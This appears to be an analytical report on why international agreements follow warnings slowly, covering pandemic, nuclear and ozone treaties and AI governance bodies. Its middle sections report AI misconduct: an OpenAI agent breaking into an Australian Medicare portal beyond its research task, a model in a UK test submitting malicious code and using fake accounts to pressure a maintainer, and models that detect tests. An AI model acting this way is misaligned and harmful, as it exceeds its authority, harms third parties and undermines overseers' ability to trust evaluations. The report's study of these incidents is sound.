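African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits be treated as equally important. Under the "federated model" they propose, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms for using the data and sign a contract with the WHO to share what it makes (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Critics of strict conditions say companies may be able to get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding data somewhere is different from timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has warned that ideological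 polarization could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

The dispute shows a limit of agreeing on rules before anyone knows whom they will hurt. Governments do not know where the next pandemic will start, but they already know whether their countries have vaccine factories, so uncertainty about the outbreak does little to make the bargain easier.

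Long talks are also hard on negotiators. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the original negotiations, said in September that delay was risky because the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start move on. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) also quotes Ethiopia's former health minister, Lia Tadesse, recalling that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have one or two. Amprou returned in November to help lead the talks. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members now aim to finish the annex for the May 2027 Assembly. That would be more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

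### Years from warning to agreement

The table shows the time to each agreement from both the first authoritative warning and the shock. A warning counts as authoritative if it came from an official body or a leading scientific journal, or if an accident had already exposed the problem. The agreement date is the day governments adopted the text.

| Agreement | First authoritative warning | Shock | Adopted | Years from warning | Years from shock |
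|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions on nuclear accidents | IAEA model agreements, 1967 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | June 1994 | 15 | 8.1 |
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | 13 | 2.3 |
| Revised health regulations | Assembly's request, 1995 | SARS alert, March 2003 | May 2005 | 10 | 2.2 |
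| Amended health regulations | Review of the 2009 influenza response, 2011 | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | June 2024 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Same review, 2011 | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | May 2025, not in force | 14 | 5.3 |
| Stricter treaty rules for reactors | No single date | Fukushima, March 2011 | None | – | None in 15 years |

The warning dates are debatable. This section uses the 2011 review because it concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, but critics could pick an earlier document. Dating the ozone warning from Crutzen's work would add about four years to the time between warning and agreement. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on case studies of hazards since 1896, began with the same problem of identifying the first credible scientific warning.

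For the five agreements in force, the median delay is 13 years from the warning and a little over two years from the shock. This supports Blix less strongly than it appears to, because part of the difference is automatic. The warning came before the shock in every row, so the delay from the shock had to be shorter whether or not the shock had any effect.

Comparing the pace of negotiations before and after a shock is a fairer test. The World Health Assembly's request for new health regulations had gone eight years without a result when SARS appeared, and members then finished in about two. Governments took almost eleven years after Molina and Rowland's paper to sign an ozone convention, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. They agreed on limits two and a half years later, after the ozone hole was discovered. Both cases fit the idea that a shock speeds up negotiations, but the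 earlier work also made the later work quicker, and drafts tend to move faster as they near completion.

Governments have also made many treaties without a disaster to prompt them. Watanabe lists a 1963 convention on liability for nuclear damage, a 1972 treaty against dumping waste at sea and a 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material. The Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1992 climate convention also came before the disasters they were meant to prevent, or were not prompted by any single disaster. Blix was therefore right to say "often", since states do not act only after a shock.

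A disaster may matter more for what happens after a treaty is signed than for the signing itself. The liability convention took 14 years to come into force and the convention on protecting nuclear material took about seven, while the notification convention after Chernobyl took 31 days. Governments can sign a treaty to look responsible and then put off ratifying it, which is harder to do while voters are worried about fallout.

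### Five conditions

If some shocks lead to agreements and others don't, something else must make the difference. The Option Space suggests five conditions that need to be in place beforehand:

- an existing institution that can bring governments together and draft rules;
- clear attribution, so that nobody can dispute the cause;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political alignment, meaning that the important governments have compatible interests;
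- a solution that is ready to use.

The list builds on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. Kingdon called these moments policy windows, and they can close quickly.

The next table applies the five conditions to the seven shocks. Several entries are debatable.

| Shock | Institution | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Alignment | Ready solution | New binding rules |
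|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Clear | No | No | No | No |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Unclear until 1987–88 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Clear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Clear | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Clear | Little | No | Yes | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but slowly |

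An institution already existed in every case, so we cannot tell from these cases how much having one matters. The Option Space reasonably argues that without the IAEA the Chernobyl conventions would have taken years. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, and it might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments. For comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure. But the IAEA also existed during the nuclear accidents of 1979 and 2011, and neither led to a treaty.

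A clear cause is an even weaker explanation, because the cause was clear in all three cases that led to no binding rules. It may still affect how well governments cooperate afterwards. The Option Space describes the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory as a notable barrier to cooperation.

All four disasters that led to binding rules caused harm across borders, but so did Ebola, which led to none. Negotiations seem to go faster when a solution is already available. The Chernobyl and SARS drafters started from existing texts, while negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement had to work out a new bargain. Even a ready solution can fail, as Switzerland's proposed amendment did in 2015.

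Political alignment fits the outcomes best, but it is the hardest condition to test. The usual evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement, which makes the explanation circular. To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate what each government stood to gain and lose before the talks began, as Barrett does in his model.

The basic objection is that a few hand-picked cases cannot separate the effects of five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. False patterns are also likely. A condition unrelated to the outcome, with a 50% chance of matching it in each case, would still match in at least six of the seven cases about 6% of the time. A researcher who considered 50 such conditions should expect about three to fit that well by luck.

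The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, often mentioned in debates on AI and varied in their results. Including failures is a strength, because a list of only successful treaties would make it look as if every shock leads to an agreement. But well-known cases are still a biased sample, since people soon forget disasters that change nothing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* found many examples of officials ignoring even "loud and late" warnings. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap, and calls the list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". It suggests adding acid rain, the 1973 oil crisis and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as further cases.

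More cases would help, but so would comparing different agreements after the same disaster. After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly on rules for notification but slowly on rules for reactor safety. After COVID-19, they agreed on changes to the health regulations in about four years but have still not agreed on how to share pathogens. Within each pair, the institution, the cause and the harm were the same, and agreement was slower where governments had to give up more, which is consistent with Barrett's model. Two pairs are still few, however, and negotiators usually settle the easy parts first, so some of the difference in speed would probably appear without any disaster.

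## How international bodies have handled warnings about AI so far

Governments began preparing for dangers from AI before any disaster forced them to. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Since then governments have set up bodies to assess AI, opened several sets of talks and dealt with the first incidents in which an AI system attacked a real target on its own.

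The three lags apply somewhat differently to AI. No organization can declare an AI emergency, so the decision lag has no official end. The nearest thing to a formal alarm is a government's announcement that something has gone wrong. Detection also depends on different people. While a doctor outside the health ministry can notice a strange pneumonia, often only the company that runs an AI model has a record of what it did.

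### Bodies that assess AI

The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The UN, the EU, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) and 29 governments each nominated an adviser. Advisers can comment, but the writers have full discretion over the content, so they cannot be held up over a sentence by delegates, as happens at the IPCC.

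This makes the report quick to produce. The first full edition came out about 15 months after Bletchley, while the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions took four and a half years. It also leaves governments less committed to the findings. The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. Withdrawing support was easy because the American government had never approved the text.

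The 2025 edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society such as job losses. Scams and fake sexual images were already doing harm. Experts disagreed most about whether people could lose control of AI systems. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The report called the problem facing governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may waste effort on a danger that never appears, but if they wait for proof, they may have no time left to respond. The cost-loss rule addresses the same choice, but for AI there are no agreed figures for the probability or the loss.

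By 2026 some of the evidence had become firmer. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had finished in the top 5% of teams in a large hacking competition. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. Yearly publication was judged too slow for the subject, so two short updates came out between editions, in October and November 2025.

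The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The same resolution created a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Fudan University. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity, and their remit does not cover military AI.

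The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than five months after the panel's members were appointed. The panel was most concerned about concentration, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026). The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel counted more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines around the world and found that hardly anyone had tested whether they work. AI companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products. The panel asked for more independent evaluation and common standards, but it has no power to set or enforce them.

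Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its members describe the same evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not count the two reports as two fully independent warnings, just as they should count three reports from one informant as one. The agreement between them still has some value because the UN panel draws its members from every region, including countries that had little part in the Bletchley process.

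At the launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations (2026)). This is the closest anyone has come to a formal alarm about AI in general. It had no legal effect, because the Secretary-General has no power over AI comparable to the WHO Director-General's power over outbreaks.

National AI safety institutes do testing that neither group of report writers can do. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of such institutes. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. China is not a member. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and the network did the same in December 2025, becoming the International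 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Body | Who controls the text | May recommend policy | May test AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The authors | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | The members | Only in general terms | No |
| National institutes | Each institute and its government | Depends on the country | Yes, usually by agreement with the company |

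Britain created its AI institute without any legal right to demand access to a model, and the network of AI institutes cannot order a company or a member government to do anything. IAEA inspectors have a right of access because governments signed safeguards agreements. The AI institutes have mostly relied on companies to give them access voluntarily, and a company can withdraw that access.

### The Medicare breach

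On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

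| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
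| 24 September | Government tells the public | 97 |

The 83-day detection lag had two parts with different causes. For 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. Its staff found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a very large case of Wohlstetter's problem of telling signals from noise. But the company had created the noise itself and could have watched its agents more closely while they worked.

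For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not. The company may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but the released documents do not show that it needed all of it. When it did write, it used an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Either fear of blame or an ordinary backlog would explain the delay.

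The Australian government then took 14 days to make the breach public. It spent the first five confirming that the weakness was real. After that, some staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The delay was short by the standards of the WHO or the IAEA. An earlier announcement would have changed little, since Services Australia had begun securing the portal within days.

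The known harm was small. The agent read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, raised it in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

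The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and intends to propose an AI safety law in 2027. According to Information Age, the breach strengthened the case for the law, which ministers were already considering. If parliament passes it next year, the response lag for a binding rule will be between three and fifteen months. That would be quick, but the law would bind companies only in their dealings with one country.

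### A test that reached a real target

The summer's other warning came from a test by a public body, the UK AI Security Institute. In July the institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute published its study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October and reported that no harm had resulted.

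Its researchers replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done it. The model might have thought the target was part of the test, but telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

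Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might have behaved better because they detected a test. Bengio and colleagues had described this difficulty in February, so their general forecast proved useful within months.

The institute saw the behaviour first-hand, so it did not lose 83 days as Australia did. It still took about three months to publish its study, partly because it replayed the test. The study was far more informative than a prompt notice would have been, but aviation investigators normally publish an early bulletin and then a full report. The episode also showed that testing itself carries risk, because a government body had let a model without safeguards reach strangers' software over the internet.

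### Who had to report

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest thing to an international reporting duty for AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

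If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. It is debatable whether the limit applied, because the agent was an internal system, the victim was outside the EU, and the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage or disrupted critical infrastructure. Even if OpenAI had reported on time, the report would have gone to Brussels, and the Australian government might have learned nothing from it.

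The WHO's 24-hour rule for outbreaks binds governments, while the reporting duty in the AI Act binds companies. In the Medicare breach, the missing warning was from an American company to another country's government. A duty on governments alone would not have produced that warning unless American officials had known of the breach themselves.

### Statements, procedures and duties

Agreements between governments on AI differ in what they require. A statement records a shared view. A procedure sets up an ongoing process, such as an annual report or a line for urgent calls, but governments may ignore what comes out of it. Under a binding duty, a government or company that does nothing breaks the law.

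| Date | Step | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Nothing enforceable |
| May 2024 | AI companies' safety commitments in Seoul | Statement | Voluntary plans for severe risks |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | Binding on countries that ratify it | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
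| November 2024 | Network of national institutes | Procedure | Cooperation on testing |
| August 2025 | EU rules for general-purpose models take effect | Binding on companies | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| August 2025 | UN panel and Global Dialogue | Procedure | Annual reports and regular meetings |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Procedure | Talks; no published duty to use the channel |
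| November 2026 | Trump and Xi on military AI | Oral statement | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Talks on autonomous weapons | Procedure | A draft by 2028, in a form not yet decided |

The EU's rules took effect 21 months after Bletchley, which looks like the fastest move from warning to legal duty. Lawmakers were working from an existing draft, however, as with the Chernobyl conventions. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the warnings of 2023 affected mainly the part on general-purpose models, which was still being negotiated.

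### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley moved away from its subject. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further on paper, agreeing to define the thresholds at which an AI model would pose a severe risk in time for the next summit.

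Such thresholds could have become the pre-agreed triggers that supporters of better rules favour, but they did not materialize. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on investment and access to AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. A year later, nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of a summit in New Delhi, which dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration's broad support and voluntary commitments are much what Barrett's model of treaties would predict.

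Companies carried out more of the Seoul programme than governments did. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety plans in 2025. But each company sets its own safety limit and can change it.

The Global Dialogue now gives every UN member a seat. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, discussed the scientific panel's findings in four groups of topics, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, and a new report from the panel will inform it, according to Mila, the Canadian institute that Bengio founded. A yearly meeting can follow slow trends such as the concentration of computing power, but it can't do much about an incident like the Medicare breach. That breach happened less than three weeks before the first session, and the Australian government learned of it only two months after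 the session.

### Washington and Beijing

About 90% of the relevant computing power is in the United States and China, according to the UN panel, which suggests that their governments matter far more than the rest. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed, but Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

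The September summit between the United States and China in Washington produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical sentences both governments published about it side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses AI.

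The agreement leaves out what it would need to work as a warning system. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement gave few details, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

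Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not accept a duty to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents until 1971. A working line is worth having before anyone agrees on when to use it. But a government embarrassed by its own AI accident has the same reasons to stay silent as China had over SARS or the Soviet Union had over Chernobyl, and a channel without a duty to report does not change those reasons.

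The two presidents met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the other, the promise covers only a "major military operation". An autonomous drone that picks its own targets in a small raid would break the first version but might not break the second.

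Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of military AI, but no written statement released after their talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. At the same gathering, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

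The United States and China both signed the warning at Bletchley in 2023, but they took almost three years to set up a way to tell each other about an AI incident. Doubt about the danger can explain part of the delay, since the evidence was thinner in 2023, but rivalry probably explains more. Bessent defended the military understanding by insisting that it had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview said that American laboratories had to stay ahead of China's.

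### Autonomous weapons

Talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision have lasted much longer. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on these weapons. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the subject, and they held their first meeting on it in May 2014.

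On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the parties agreed to begin work on an international text. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 states had supported negotiations on a binding ban. The final mandate is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and leaves open whether it would be binding. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

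The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the result, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the working group on biological weapons, was among those pressing for more and said that "diplomats are very slow."

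Governments have understood the proposed weapons from the start, so weak signals do not explain why the talks have taken 13 years. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks. The countries that resisted binding rules include leading makers of military AI, which expect it to give them an advantage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the November decision a "significant achievement". It is the first time the parties have set out to write a text of this kind by a set date.

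Activists say that during the delay, armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. With each deployment, more armies have something to lose from a ban.

Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty. Inside the convention, a text ready in 2028 will need consensus again, and if it is binding, it will apply only to countries that ratify it.

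## Will warnings about AI follow the same pattern?

Governments held talks for 13 years before they started drafting rules on autonomous weapons. People who expect a similar delay over AI in general usually argue by analogy with earlier dangers, which also crossed borders and which governments mostly acted on late despite expert warnings. The strength of this argument depends on how closely AI resembles those dangers, and it resembles them only in some respects.

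The comparison with nuclear weapons is especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. The works also list differences: AI is mostly software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

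### Why the delay could be longer

AI can change in months, while an international assessment can take years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions took four and a half years. At the estimated rate, the cost of training a model would fall from $100 million to about $560,000 in that time. A report could warn about an ability that three companies had when work began, and reach ministers when hundreds of groups could afford to train a model with it. Over the 15 months that the first full International AI Safety Report took, the cost would fall only about fourfold. A warning about a type of danger, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, stays useful much longer than a warning about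 particular models.

Inspectors also have less to measure with AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Researchers have no comparable test that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance and satisfy experts everywhere. North Korea could not easily explain away the americium in its plutonium, but a government or company can always object that a test of a model was unrealistic.

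Causes are also harder to establish. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to real and constructed incidents. It found that nobody could answer the question for a single conversation between a distressed person and a chatbot, even where the pattern across many conversations was worrying. Private companies also hold the evidence. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI chose to report it.

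Rivalry between the leading states may matter most. Hatz recounts the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it would have locked in the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from third countries. If AI follows that course, Washington and Beijing will not accept real limits until each doubts it can pull decisively ahead. Waiting for that moment would be risky, because in one model of technology races that Hatz reviews, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

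Critics of the nuclear comparison also argue that the bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a shared view of the danger, which they lack for AI. The point is fair, but even with that shared view, governments were slow to agree on controls. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

### Why it could be shorter

An outbreak can start in any country, while the most advanced AI comes from a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors would know where to look, which could considerably shorten the detection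 lag if companies or governments let them in. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power, and says the case weakens if it doesn't.

The main objection concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that despite American limits on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025 that it said rivalled leading closed systems. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers stripped a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Although few companies can train the newest models, many people can use and alter slightly older ones.

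Whether people can download a model affects the response lag more than any other feature of AI. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, much faster than any government has contained an epidemic. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so an early warning is most useful before the model is released.

Some developers also warn the public themselves. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, by contrast, resisted limits for about a decade. But a company risks losing more customers by reporting its own accident than by giving a general warning about future systems, which may be one reason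 OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach. Executives whom President Trump gathered in September 2026 signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

Governments already have testing institutes and partial drafts of the rules they might need. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes China, the European Union and the United States separately arriving at similar measures, including rapid incident reports and stronger responses for more capable models. Existing drafts also sped up the conventions adopted after Chernobyl, but those conventions required little of governments, so drafts on AI may speed up only modest agreements.

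### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can test the rival explanations of delay on the next serious warning if they write down what each one predicts beforehand. Suppose a national institute finds that a widely used AI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the police know of nobody who has tried.

| Explanation of delay | Prediction | Sign in its favour | Sign against it |
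|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signals | Governments wait while experts dispute the test | They act within weeks once a second team confirms it | They accept the result and still do nothing for months |
| Fear of blame | Staff at the company or institute hesitate to report | Reports come sooner where the law protects those who make them | Protected and unprotected staff report equally slowly |
| Governments' interests | Statements come quickly, costly limits slowly | States restrict foreign models but spare domestic ones with the same result | The United States and China both restrict their own companies |
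| No rules agreed in advance | Action is faster where a trigger already exists | Reports arrive within days under the EU's deadlines and later elsewhere | Companies miss the deadlines, or officials file the reports and do nothing |
| Disasters are necessary | No binding rules follow until people are hurt | Governments adopt limits only after an attack | Governments adopt limits because of the test alone |

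Several of these predictions could come true together. In the first month, it would be hard to tell whether weak signals or governments' interests were delaying action, because a government that doesn't want to act can always ask for another test. The difference should become clearer once an independent team has repeated the result. Fear of blame is harder to detect, because that requires knowing when staff first understood the problem. The documents Australia released on the Medicare breach show how useful dated internal records can be.

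A more immediate test began in November 2026, when António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados to create a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If governments' interests are the main obstacle, we should expect them to agree on sharing incident reports well before they accept outside oversight of their own companies. Binding oversight by the end of 2027 that covers American and Chinese developers would be strong evidence against that explanation. A framework that only encourages openness would be consistent with it, but also with the view that the evidence is still too weak.

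### An IAEA for AI

In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI rules like those on nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Belfield had already described how such a system might develop. National institutes would test the leading models, build up their network and agree on safeguards through the AI summits. An International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and try out audits of data centres. Only countries that followed its safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

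Governments have taken the first steps, but the summits did not produce the safeguards. Belfield expected the work to take years or decades, and so far progress has stopped at the point where countries would have had to accept limits.

His import rule resembles the trade penalties that helped the Montreal Protocol. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which states would refuse AI products from countries that the agency had not certified, much as they keep out aircraft from countries without approved safety standards. Either rule could persuade countries that need foreign chips or customers. It would have less influence over China, which makes its own chips and models, or over the United States, whose companies dominate the market and would be hard to shut out.

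*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would lack the knowledge that makes the IAEA credible, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent way to measure AI abilities. Supporters answer that inspectors could count chips instead. One study in Hatz's review concludes that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

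By a rough calculation, a registry that missed a few thousand chips would still catch the largest AI projects, but not projects the size of those at the frontier a few years ago. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or 5,000 chips if each cost $32,000. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. They could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in less than four months.

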